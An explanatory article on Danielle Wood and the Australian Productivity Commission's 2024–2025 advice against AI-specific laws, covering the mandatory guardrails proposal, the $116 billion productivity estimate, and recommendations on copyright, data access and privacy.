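# Danielle Wood and the Productivity Commission's case against AI-specific laws

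## Danielle Wood, the Productivity Commission and the guardrails proposal

Danielle Wood is an Australian economist and the chair of the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. In 2025 the Commission advised the government to write laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) only as a last resort. It also advised pausing "mandatory guardrails", a September 2024 proposal to place ten binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. This advice conflicted with the view of the government's industry department, which had concluded a year earlier that existing Australian law was inadequate for regulating AI.

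Before joining the Commission in November 2023, Wood was chief executive of the Grattan Institute, an Australian public policy think tank. Her position on AI follows from a broader view of why Australian growth has slowed. In *Growth mindset*, an address to the National Press Club, Wood (2025) said that productivity had grown over the past decade at less than a quarter of its 60-year average, and partly blamed governments for making growth a lower priority. She argued that voters want ministers to "do something" about each new problem, and that the resulting rules accumulate. Someone opening a café in Brisbane, for example, has to work through a 31-step questionnaire on approvals and licences.

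Wood objected to governments trading growth away without admitting it, not to regulation as such. On AI, she concluded that "we must not regulate our way out of this opportunity". But most of her examples came from planning, building and licensing law, and they show that rules can be expensive, which few people doubt. On technology law, she offered only a brief appeal to overseas experience.

Wood is the best-known advocate of the Commission's AI advice, but other people led the work. Stephen King, a commissioner who also teaches economics part-time at Monash University, contributed to the Commission's 2024 papers on AI and ran the 2025 inquiry with fellow commissioner Julie Abramson. Wood's statements in speeches and interviews are therefore separate from the inquiry reports' recommendations, even where the two agree.

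### What the Commission does

In *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia* (2026), Wood told the podcaster Joseph Walker that she describes the Commission as "the government's think tank". She said its independence matters because "we sometimes have to tell government hard truths". The Productivity Commission Act 1998 protects that independence. However, the Commission cannot make law, and the government can ignore its advice.

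An inquiry starts when the Treasurer sends the Commission written terms of reference. Commissioners and staff then gather evidence, take public submissions and meet interested parties. In the AI inquiry, they published an interim report with draft recommendations, took submissions on the draft, and delivered a final report to the Treasurer. The Commission also publishes research papers and makes submissions to other bodies' consultations. It did both on AI before the inquiry began.

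The Productivity Commission's terms of reference shaped its case against AI-specific laws. The final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) records that the Treasurer asked for reforms that would raise productivity, with the benefits measured where possible, rather than for ways to protect Australia from AI. The Commission considered harms at some length, but treated them as a constraint on a growth policy, whereas the industry department had started from the harms.

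Two measures of productivity recur in the Commission's work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and the same equipment. A standard approximation links them:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in multifactor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

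If capital earns 40% of national income and capital per hour worked grows by 5%, labour productivity rises by about 2% even without any improvement in how work is done. Economists call this capital deepening. AI can raise labour productivity this way, since a firm may buy more equipment per worker to automate tasks. It can also do so without capital deepening, since each worker may get more done with the same computer.

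### The 2024 research papers

The Commission set out most of its position in *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, three short papers released on 1 February 2024. Wood had then been chair for less than three months, and the list of contributors includes King but not her.

The Productivity Commission expected most Australian businesses to acquire AI by default, through updates to software they already use. Estimates of how many had already acquired it varied widely, from 1% of businesses in official statistics to more than 40% in a survey by the national science agency, CSIRO, partly because business owners often do not know that their software contains AI. In controlled experiments, call-centre operators became 14% more productive with an AI tool, and some programmers wrote code up to twice as fast. But there was little evidence that AI caused productivity gains across whole firms, since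 firms that were already more productive might be the ones adopting it.

The Commission's explanation was that new technologies take time to raise productivity because firms first have to retrain staff and rebuild processes. Electrification, for example, took about two decades to show up in industrial productivity figures. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but it also means that disappointing early figures would be weak evidence against the optimistic view. The Commission concluded that private firms would mostly adopt AI without direct government help. It thought governments could do more by using AI well themselves, building skills and digital infrastructure, sharing data and making the rules clear. It saw little point in sponsoring a domestic AI industry. Wood later similarly told Walker that governments should use industry policy sparingly and only with a solid case.

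In its paper on regulation, the one that matters most for what came later, the Productivity Commission proposed that governments work through a series of steps before writing any new rule. They should look at how people use AI, or soon will, and ask whether that use makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. For example, they should compare a self-driving car with a licensed human driver rather than with a world without road deaths. Governments should then work out who can control the risk and whether existing law already covers it. If the law has a gap, they should amend it. They should consider a new law only if amendment fails and the new law's benefits exceed its costs.

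Three terms describe the kinds of law at issue:

- **Technology-neutral regulation** targets a harm whatever tool causes it. The Commission's example concerned AI that emits inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long, a possibility that European discussion of AI law had raised. Australia already caps driving hours, so the result is illegal however a trucking company brings it about.
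- **AI-specific regulation** applies because someone uses AI. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses and attaches duties to others according to their risk.
- **Outcomes-based regulation** requires a result and leaves open how an organisation reaches it.

The Commission tends to conflate technology neutrality with a focus on outcomes, and in 2024 it defined technology-neutral law as law that focuses on outcomes. But a law can have one feature without the other. For example, a rule that every business must show its customers a privacy notice is technology-neutral, but it prescribes a process and doesn't guarantee a particular result.

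The regulation paper also described Australia as, to some extent, a "regulation taker". The phrase adapts "price taker", economists' term for a buyer or seller too small to move the market price. Australia imports much of its AI, and Australian developers want to sell abroad, so the rules of large markets affect Australia anyway. Developers might decide not to sell in Australia if it regulated the design of AI models more strictly than those markets, while lighter regulation would change little because developers would still build to European or American requirements. One suggestion was to accept overseas standards, so that a tool that met EU rules could count as meeting the matching Australian ones.

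This argument is strong for the design of models but much weaker for their use, since no foreign regulator supervises how an Australian hospital or employer applies a model to Australians. It also depends on some large market having rules worth relying on. A country that relies on Europe's AI Act to constrain developers benefits from the kind of law the Commission advises against for Australia.

The Productivity Commission argued that AI had raised both the value of data and the damage that misusing it could do. It ranked Australia among the worst performers in the OECD for the availability and accessibility of data, and called for a national data strategy. It doubted that consent protects people much when they have no real alternative to a service. It also suggested that clear arrangements for text and data mining, the copying of works for computer analysis, could greatly boost AI development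 in Australia. It thought Australia could learn from other major economies, which used copyright exceptions for this purpose.

The core of the 2025 advice was at least eighteen months old when the interim report appeared. The February 2024 papers already included the advice to use existing law first, the comparison with a realistic alternative, the preference for technology-neutral rules and even the phrase "last resort". On their release, King warned against "overzealous lawmaking", according to the Productivity Commission's summary. In May 2024 the Productivity Commission's *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a submission to a Senate committee, repeated that regulation should enable adoption, not stifle it.

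Some of the Commission's positions changed. In 2024 it thought it impossible to know how far AI would deliver on its potential, but in 2025 it put that potential at $116 billion over a decade. On guardrails, the Commission's early papers asked only that the government check carefully for conflict with overseas rules. In those papers the Commission also allowed for AI-specific laws with a built-in review after, say, five years, when the government would renew or remove them. It set aside artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, because nobody had developed it and the papers dealt with existing technology.

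### The mandatory guardrails proposal

While the Commission was recommending patience, the government was moving towards binding rules. In January 2024 it announced that it was considering guardrails for high-risk AI, through new AI-specific law or changes to existing law. The Minister for Industry and Science (2024), Ed Husic, launched the detailed proposal that September, saying that Australians wanted stronger protections. According to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

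The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) is the proposal itself. The department judged the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Much Australian law acts after harm has occurred, and much of it binds the business that uses an AI system, not the company that built it. A person who suspects that an algorithm treated them unfairly may be unable to find out how it reached its decision, which makes existing rights hard to use. The department wanted duties that apply before a system reaches the market, as they do for medicines and medical devices. It proposed that organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to:

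1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, internal capability and legal compliance;
2. run a process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor systems afterwards;
5. make meaningful human control or intervention possible;
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
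7. give people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that certifies compliance with the other duties.

An organisation would have to complete the conformity assessment before putting a system on the market, then repeat it periodically and after any significant change. The department left open whether developers could assess themselves or would need an outside assessor. The duties would apply to developers, who build or adapt AI, and to deployers, who supply it or use it to provide a product or service. Ordinary end users would have no duties.

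For AI systems with known or foreseeable uses, the guardrails would apply to those classed as "high-risk", which the department proposed to define by six principles instead of a fixed list. An organisation would consider the risks to people's human rights, their physical or mental health and safety, and their legal position; to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups; and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would also consider how severe and widespread each effect would be. A program that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk. A program that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not, and neither would the face recognition that unlocks a phone. Principles adapt to new uses better than a list does, but each business has to judge for itself whether the law applies to it.

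The department treated general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, differently. It defined them as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them, in effect dropping the risk test. It reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The department invited other views, and asked whether a threshold based on computing power would be a better marker of high risk. Separately, it wanted any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government.

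The department proposed three legal options. Under a domain-specific approach, the government would write the guardrails into existing laws one sector at a time. A framework law would set common definitions and duties, which existing regulators would enforce through amended versions of their own legislation. The most ambitious option was an Australian AI Act covering the whole economy, with its own enforcement system. The choice affected how much the guardrails could achieve. Under the domain-specific approach, for instance, duties that apply before a product goes on sale could exist only in fields where the law already allows them, such as medical devices.

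An AI Act was therefore only one of three routes in Husic's proposal, although critics and supporters could easily treat it as the whole plan. The duties would have been AI-specific under any of the routes, since they applied because an organisation used AI. In its first formal response, the October consultation submission *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission ruled out an AI Act, saw advantages in the domain-specific approach and was willing to consider a framework law. Ten months later it wanted the whole proposal paused.

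### The 2025 inquiry

The change resulted from a request by the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. The Commission received his terms of reference on 13 December 2024. They covered five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda: a dynamic economy, workforce skills, data and digital technology, care services, and the shift to net zero emissions. Chalmers asked for interim reports in mid-2025 and final reports within twelve months. AI was one part of the data and digital technology inquiry, which also covered access to data, privacy and digital financial reporting.

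The interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) appeared on 5 August 2025, with submissions due by 15 September. It had a large audience because it came out two weeks before Chalmers's Economic Reform Roundtable, a three-day meeting of ministers, the opposition's Treasury spokesman, business, unions, community groups and academics that opened in the Cabinet room on 19 August. Wood promoted all five interim reports in her Press Club address the day before the roundtable, and named data and digital technology as the area most likely to "shift the dial" on productivity in the coming years.

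King and Abramson signed the final report on 10 December 2025, three days before the deadline, and it became public on 19 December. By then the government had released its National AI Plan, which relies first on existing law, so the Productivity Commission called the mandatory guardrails the government's "previous proposal".

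## The estimated gains, and the proposals on copyright, data and privacy

The Commission wanted to protect an economic opportunity it valued at $116 billion over a decade. The calculation is in appendix B of its final report. The report also dealt with copyright, data sharing and privacy, where the Commission thought existing law might be holding back AI or the data it depends on.

### How the Commission reached $116 billion

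The Productivity Commission used a task-based method. It estimated what share of economic activity AI will affect and how much more productive that activity will become, then multiplied the two. The justification is Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how gains in one part of an economy add up to gains in the whole. The method counts only efficiency gains in existing work, so it leaves out new products, faster scientific research and later adjustments in the economy.

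For the share of activity, the Commission started from an estimate that AI could help with 20% of tasks, and then asked how often it would pay firms to use it. It assumed that half of adoption would involve systems built for a single firm, which would be profitable for 50% of those tasks. The other half would involve ready-made products, profitable for 90%. The average is 70%, so:

20% of tasks × 70% profitable = 14% of economic activity

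The gain on each affected task comes from experiments in which AI saved about 27% of labour. The Commission used 21.5%, because AI helps less with difficult tasks. It then had to work out how much of this saving counts as multifactor productivity, which depends on whether AI saves capital too. If a factory can make do with eight workers instead of ten but still needs the whole building, it saves only labour, which earns 53% of Australian income. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would save labour alone and half would save labour and capital together:

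½ × (53% × 21.5%) + ½ × 21.5% = 16.4% gain on affected tasks

Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% rise in multifactor productivity over ten years. The Commission divided this by labour's share of income, 0.53, to get a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. The division allows for capital deepening, since firms tend to invest more when their workers and equipment become more productive. So a little over half of the 4.3% comes directly from AI, and the rest comes from extra investment that the Commission assumed would follow.

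Australia's GDP in 2023–24 was $2.67 trillion, and 4.3% of that is $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. By the end of the decade, Australia would produce $116 billion more each year than it would without AI. The phrase "over the next decade" makes it easy to misread this figure as a ten-year total. If the gain built up evenly, the extra output over the ten years would be about $640 billion, a total the Commission did not calculate.

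The conversion to GDP also assumes that population, employment and working hours stay at current levels. If AI put many people out of work for long periods, output per hour could rise by 4.3% while GDP rose by less.

### The comparison with Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same method for the United States and got less than a quarter of the Commission's result.

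| Input | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saving on affected tasks | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Multifactor productivity gain on affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

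Most of the difference comes from adoption. Using the Commission's adoption rate in Acemoglu's calculation raises his result to about 1.6%, while using only its higher gain per task raises it to about 0.8%.

The Commission had good reasons to change the adoption rate. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which estimated how many tasks individual firms could profitably automate at 2022 computing prices. Those prices have been falling quickly. The same study found that 88% of tasks would be profitable to automate if one system could serve the whole United States, which is closer to how companies sell chatbots. A chatbot subscription cost around $40 a month, while the Commission calculated that a 1% rise in the average worker's productivity is worth $150 a month.

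The other change is less certain, because the even split between the two kinds of saving was judged rather than measured. If AI saved only labour, the Commission's formula would give about $80 billion instead of $116 billion. If AI always saved capital as well, it would give about $150 billion.

Estimates in the studies the Commission reviewed ranged from Acemoglu's 0.5% to 13%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached 13% by comparing AI with past technological revolutions, and 6.8% by using the task-based method. The Commission concluded that a gain above 2.3% was likely, partly because most of the other studies had found more. But several of those studies share a method and some of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

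Wood told Walker in 2026 that labour productivity growth of about 4% over a decade was "a conservative case" and "very achievable". That would roughly double Australia's recent growth rate. She said the Commission had not modelled a more optimistic scenario, and that much larger gains would depend on AI speeding up innovation.

The assumptions about what AI can do can fairly be called "conservative", because most of the experiments behind them tested early models and AI has improved greatly since. The assumption about how fast firms will use AI is less clearly conservative. The formula assumes that firms will take up every profitable use within ten years, but Wood told Walker that businesses would need "years to decades" to build AI into the way they work.

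### What the estimate can support

The Productivity Commission acknowledged that it could not directly estimate the effects of its AI reforms, and offered the value of AI as a benchmark instead. The $116 billion is an estimate of what AI is worth to Australia. It does not measure what mandatory guardrails would cost, because the Commission's formula has no term for regulation. When the Commission released the interim report, King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could see Australia "fall behind the curve". To put a dollar value on that risk, the Commission would have needed to estimate how much such rules reduce adoption.

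Suppose, as an invented example, that the guardrails reduced profitable adoption from 70% to 60% of the tasks that AI could help with. The gain in multifactor productivity would fall to about 2.0%, the gain in labour productivity to 3.7%, and the gain in annual GDP to $99 billion. The guardrails would then cost about $17 billion a year by the end of the decade. The appendix does not indicate whether the real adoption figure would be 60%, 69% or something above 70%.

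Adoption could be above 70% if rules made businesses more confident about using AI. *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025), a paper from the technology policy institute HTI and the economic research institute e61, calls regulatory certainty a foundation for AI-driven productivity and warns that ambiguity delays adoption. If certainty raised adoption to 80%, the formula would give about $133 billion. This does not necessarily favour guardrails, since a government can also create certainty by ruling them out. But it is uncertain whether guardrails would raise or lower the estimated gains, as well as by how much.

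Later estimates have been similar. In *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia's economy* (2026), the consultancy EY modelled a gain of $95–116 billion by 2036, with multifactor productivity rising by 2.0–2.4%.

Treasury, the government's economics department, did not raise its long-term productivity forecast to account for AI. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, reported that a Treasury paper kept the assumption of 1.2% annual growth. Treasury inferred from the Commission's estimates that AI would supply "some, but not all" of that growth, according to the article on the finance site Switzer. The Commission's estimate of 4.3% over a decade is about a third of the growth Treasury assumes for such a period. Treasury also set out a more optimistic scenario, with growth of 1.5–2% a year. It was cautious partly because about two-thirds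 of companies use AI but fewer than one in ten describe their use as significant, according to ACS, the professional association for Australia's technology sector.

Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, a set of 40-year projections published later that month, opens with a chapter on the "AI revolution" and calls AI a defining influence on the economy. Yet it projects average GDP growth of 2% a year, down from 3% over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will grow more slowly and age.

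Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, attacked this mismatch in The Point, the institute's opinion and news site. He noted that Treasury's 1.2% was no better than productivity growth ten years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. He accused the Commission of a similar "bait and switch" for saying AI could transform the global economy and then estimating that it would make only a minor contribution to growth. He wrote that an extra $26 billion would be "almost invisible" in a $2.7 trillion economy.

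The $26 billion that Browne treated as the bottom of the Commission's own forecast is what the lowest outside estimate would imply. The Commission thought a gain of at least $116 billion likely. But Browne's broader criticism is sound. The Commission modelled AI as a tool that makes part of today's work cheaper. If AI comes to do most expert work as well as people do, the estimate will be far too low, and it is little help in deciding what laws Australia would need in that case.

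### Copyright

Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images and other works to train an AI model. Australian law requires them to get a licence for any work under copyright, but it does not apply to training in other countries. Most training happens overseas, where some copyright exceptions may allow it without a licence. Some technology companies therefore argued that Australian copyright law drives away investment.

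In its interim report, the Productivity Commission asked for views on a text and data mining exception but did not recommend one. Under the version it described, developers could copy works without permission as long as their use was fair, and courts could consider the effect on the market for each work.

Hundreds of submissions addressed the idea. Microsoft supported an exception, and CSIRO wanted one for non-commercial research. Writers, musicians, publishers and the societies that collect their royalties mostly feared losing income. The Australian Publishers Association argued that free copying would undermine businesses that invest in high-quality material. The Copyright Agency, which collects royalties, said developers could already get what they needed through licences.

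The licensing argument is strong for books, news, music and film, where a developer can easily find the owner and negotiate. OpenAI, for example, had already made a deal with News Corp. The argument is much weaker for the open web, which supplies most of the training material for many large language models. There are more than 200 million active websites, and many of their owners are hard to identify. Any one small site is worth almost nothing to a developer, so negotiating a licence could easily cost more than the licence is worth.

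Some rights holders also wanted developers to disclose what they had used for training, because owners cannot enforce their rights against copying they do not know about. The Commission weighed this against the concern that disclosure would help competitors copy a valuable dataset, and did not recommend a disclosure rule.

Before the Commission finished its final report, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. It said it would instead consult on paid collective licensing and on keeping the current law. The Commission also advised against changing copyright law for now. It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring:

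- whether a licensing market develops for open web material;
- how AI affects creators' income from royalties;
- how overseas courts limit the exceptions that developers rely on, especially "fair use" in the United States.

If these questions remained unresolved, the government could set up an independent review. The Commission reasoned that an exception might stop licensing markets from developing, and might be unnecessary if American courts required licences anyway. It would also be hard to reverse, since models trained under it would retain what they had learned.

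The Commission also considered extended collective licensing, in which one organisation sells licences on behalf of all copyright owners except those who opt out. That would spare developers millions of negotiations, but the organisation would have to keep track of a vast number of websites and divide the money among their owners. Developers might still prefer to train models overseas for free.

Walker put to Wood the case against waiting, saying he understood that the AI company Anthropic was already looking for a second country in which to train models. Wood replied that wait-and-see "actually isn't crazy". She said that the law was unsettled everywhere and that she did not think Australia's rules were much of an additional barrier.

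Australia seems likely to lose little by waiting. The Commission expected most of AI's benefits to come from using models, not training them, and the $116 billion estimate doesn't depend on where training takes place. It found no modelling of how a copyright change would affect investment in AI training in Australia. A British study estimated that a commercial exception would raise related investment by £0.8–1.8 billion, which the Commission considered very modest for an economy the size of Britain's.

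The Commission presented its copyright advice as consistent with treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort. In this case the principle counted against a change that many technology companies wanted, so it did not always favour them. In November 2026, a parliamentary report made its own recommendations on copyright.

### The Consumer Data Right

The Consumer Data Right lets customers tell a bank or energy company to share their data with an accredited business, such as the maker of a budgeting app. It matters for AI because software that compares products or handles tasks for customers often needs their data.

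Parliament designed the scheme to cover the whole economy, but it still operated only in banking and energy when the inquiry reported. Banks said they had spent $1.5 billion on it, partly because officials had issued more than 20 versions of the technical standards. But use was growing, and the scheme served about 821,000 consumers in the first half of 2025.

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission proposed new, simpler ways for people to get their data outside the existing scheme, but it dropped the idea after consultation. The competition regulator and the Tech Council of Australia preferred to improve the scheme, and the Commission found no clear need for new rules in its own case studies of shop loyalty programs and farm machinery. Machinery makers, for instance, had developed common standards because farmers wanted equipment from different brands to work together.

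The final recommendation was to make the Consumer Data Right cheaper and more flexible. Within two years, the government should let consumers share data with more third parties and make it easier for businesses to join. It should also align the scheme's privacy rules with the Privacy Act and include some government data. Later, it could relax the accreditation and technical requirements and add particular datasets instead of whole industries.

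The Productivity Commission said better data access could be worth up to $10 billion a year, but this estimate is much rougher than its $116 billion estimate for AI. The Commission judged that reforms to data access, privacy and digital financial reporting might together raise labour productivity by 0.5%, or $13 billion a year. It chose 0.5% as a midpoint between cautious and optimistic methods. It then assumed that each reform might contribute between 10% and 75% of the total, or roughly $1–10 billion a year. It did not model the Consumer Data Right changes separately. Unlike the AI estimate, however, the data estimate is meant to measure the benefit of reform.

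### Privacy

The Privacy Act 1988 regulates how government agencies and most larger businesses handle personal information, mainly through 13 principles. Some require an outcome, such as keeping information accurate, and others prescribe a procedure, such as publishing a privacy policy or notifying people when collecting their data.

The Commission argued that the procedures cost businesses money but did little to protect people. The typical privacy policy is 6,876 words long, and the competition regulator calculated that reading every policy a consumer encounters would take nearly 46 hours a month. The Commission put the direct cost of privacy programs at about $2 billion a year for some 10,000 large firms. This estimate is loose, because the Commission took costs from an international survey of firms that are unusually active on privacy and divided them by five, a factor it called "somewhat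 arbitrary".

The interim report proposed an alternative compliance path that would let a business meet its privacy obligations by achieving good privacy outcomes instead of following the prescribed procedures. The Attorney-General's Department and CSIRO were among those who objected that two sets of rules would complicate the law and make it harder to follow and enforce.

The Productivity Commission accepted the objection. Its final report recommended a single duty for every organisation that the Act covers: to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". Courts and the privacy regulator would consider:

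- **proportionality**, whether the benefit to the organisation justifies the effect on people's privacy;
- **necessity**, whether the organisation needs to use the information in that way;
- **transparency**, whether it has explained the use clearly.

The duty would apply whether or not a person had consented, so a business could no longer rely on a customer having clicked "agree". The government would phase out the 13 principles over a suggested three years, and the regulator would publish guidance and templates.

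This would shift responsibility from customers to the organisations that hold their data, so it would not be simple deregulation. The duty is also technology-neutral and outcomes-based, the combination the Commission prefers.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Businesses told the Commission that they wanted more certainty as well as more flexibility, but a broad duty offers less certainty until regulators and courts have applied it to real cases. Many submissions also supported the proposal only in part. They endorsed a "fair and reasonable" standard, but the Commission noted in a footnote that they generally had in mind an addition to the existing principles, which the Commission wanted to replace.

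## The test for new AI laws and the dispute over mandatory guardrails

The case against AI-specific laws depends on the claim that the risks of AI are "mainly existing risks", as Wood put it in her National Press Club address of 18 August 2025. AI may make it cheaper, easier and faster to cause harm, but in her view existing laws already cover most of these harms, from unsafe products to discrimination and fraud. Officials were already looking for gaps in those laws, and Wood wanted them to do so urgently and comprehensively rather than have the government pass a broad law on technology.

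Her claim is about the kinds of harm AI causes and doesn't address the amount. Fraud was illegal long before chatbots existed, but a regulator with enough staff to investigate a thousand scams may not cope with a million. In its inquiry report, the Commission accepted that scale matters, and said AI had made deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion much more serious by making them cheap. It concluded that governments should concentrate on the risk AI adds instead of treating each harm as new.

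### The order of the test

The Productivity Commission turned this idea into a test for new laws. The test starts with the steps from the 2024 papers: identify a use of AI, work out how much risk it adds, check whether existing law covers that risk, and amend the law if it does not. In its 2025 inquiry, the commission called this a gap analysis and said the agency that knows each field best should carry it out. It also said that if amendment is not enough, governments should first consider a new technology-neutral law, and consider an AI-specific one only if a technology-neutral law is not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough.

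The Commission used hiring to explain why technology-neutral laws should come first. A government can prohibit employers from discriminating against job applicants, or only from using AI to do so. The narrower rule leaves a loophole for employers who discriminate by other means. It may also become outdated when the technology changes, and it discourages firms from using AI even where their old methods were just as unfair.

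The Commission allowed for exceptions. Car importers, for example, must show that each model meets the Australian Design Rules, because the government decided that general laws would not protect people well enough from defective vehicles. The industry department had defended the guardrails on similar grounds, arguing that some products need checks before they reach the market.

The test puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new law, and it assesses one use of AI at a time. That suits a hiring tool or a diagnostic program much better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses and no single agency is responsible for them. The Commission said that reviews should begin immediately and finish as soon as possible, but it set no deadline, so a slow review would hold up any AI-specific law that depended on it.

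### Four kinds of gap

AI can create new harms or make rare ones common. Fake sexual images of real people used to be difficult and expensive to make, but AI made them cheap, and they spread online. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of someone, real or fake, without their consent. The Commission considers this a good example of technology-neutral, outcomes-based law. But the offence is aimed at people who share the images, not at companies that supply "nudify" apps for making them. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint statement by six ministers including Rowland and Wells, mentions separate work to ban those apps. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the statement to 20 July 2026.

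In other cases, the law forbids a harm but its wording may not fit AI. Treasury's review of consumer law found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to make clear what each business in the AI supply chain must do. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished product, it may not be obvious which of them is the manufacturer. The Commission would clarify the definition.

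AI can also make an offence more common even when the law clearly applies. Participants in the inquiry gave fraud, privacy breaches and environmental damage as examples. The Commission would first give regulators more resources or increase penalties for all offenders, whatever tool they use. It would consider a technology-specific law if these measures failed.

Unclear liability is the hardest gap to close. When AI causes harm, a court may have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible. It may also struggle to establish causation if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The Commission offered no general solution and said the best approach would depend on the circumstances.

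### The review of medical devices

The Commission recommended a 2024 review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) as a template for the other gap analyses. The TGA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had reviewed its own legislation. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A supplier must have such software registered before selling it.

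The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this legislation as "largely appropriate" for the growing use of AI. However, the TGA found several problems with its wording:

- Software developers often do not recognise themselves in the legal term "manufacturer".
- It is unclear who counts as the "sponsor", who has legal responsibility for a device in Australia, when an overseas company provides software through an online platform.
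- The definition of "supply" may not properly cover access to software over the internet.
- Offences apply to a "person", which makes responsibility uncertain when an AI system does something that the person who deployed it did not know about.

The TGA also found that some companies might already be breaking the law. Digital scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. Their developers say the programs only summarise, so they are not medical devices. But users reported that scribes frequently suggest diagnoses or treatments the clinician never mentioned, which would make the scribes medical devices that need approval.

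The Commission called the review particularly rigorous, but it wanted future reviews to be more specific about which harms each change would address and who should do any further work. In many of its 14 findings, the TGA called only for more review or consultation.

That further work has been slow. The TGA gave its report to the government in December 2024 and was still reviewing the definitions in July 2026. In a TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) reported that many software devices still did not comply with the law despite long transition periods. The TGA was only beginning to plan a review of health chatbots, and listed "no regulatory visibility or oversight" among its concerns about them.

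The TGA had made progress elsewhere. It had published guidance on when existing rules apply to AI and made medical software a compliance priority for 2026 and 2027, according to Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*. It had also consulted on letting developers get advance approval for relatively low-risk software updates, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash*.

The review is good evidence that medical-device law needs repair more than replacement. This law is the Commission's best example of existing law coping with AI, but it already had something like the guardrails, because it requires checks before a product goes on sale. The review is therefore weaker evidence about other fields. Employment law, for example, does not require a company to prove that its hiring software is fair before selling it.

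### Three objections to the guardrails

The Commission approved of the guardrails as voluntary guidance. It thought they described reasonable ways to manage risk and were especially useful to small businesses without formal procedures. It objected to making them compulsory.

In submissions on the interim report, business groups generally wanted mandatory rules to wait for the gap analyses, while unions, child-safety organisations and groups concerned with catastrophic risk wanted dedicated legislation sooner. Others, including the Law Council of Australia, supported gap analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails.

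The Commission objected that the proposed guardrails would cover every high-risk use of AI, even where existing law, or a technology-neutral amendment to it, might be enough. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) replied that the government could reform existing laws and develop the guardrails at the same time. It recommended a quick, high-level gap analysis to guide the reforms, alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission answered that nobody could design guardrails that fitted clearly with other rules until the results of the gap analyses were known.

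HTI's argument is more convincing. In its 2024 review, the TGA compared its legislation with the proposed guardrails at about the time the department was consulting on them. The government could have used that comparison to exempt medical devices from any duties they already met. The claim that the proposal ignored existing law is also exaggerated, since two of the department's three legal options would have worked through existing laws or regulators. The objection is stronger for fields that no agency had reviewed, where the extent of any duplication was unknown.

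A gap analysis also may not settle whether a gap exists. Enterprise agreements and industry awards already require employers to consult employees about major workplace changes. Unions told the inquiry that these requirements were inadequate for AI, while employers disagreed. The Commission noted the dispute without resolving it. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation. The committee had heard that staff often feel managers impose AI on them, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

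The Commission also objected that the proposal treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, which could include everyday tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Using a chatbot to write a birthday message creates very little risk, but the developer would still have all ten duties. The department had anticipated this objection, arguing that nobody can foresee every use of such a model. King and Abramson did not answer that argument directly in the final report, and their test does little to address it because it starts from a known use.

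A threshold that covered only the most capable models would have met much of this objection. In November 2026 the government moved in that direction by announcing mandatory safeguards for "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most advanced models (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).

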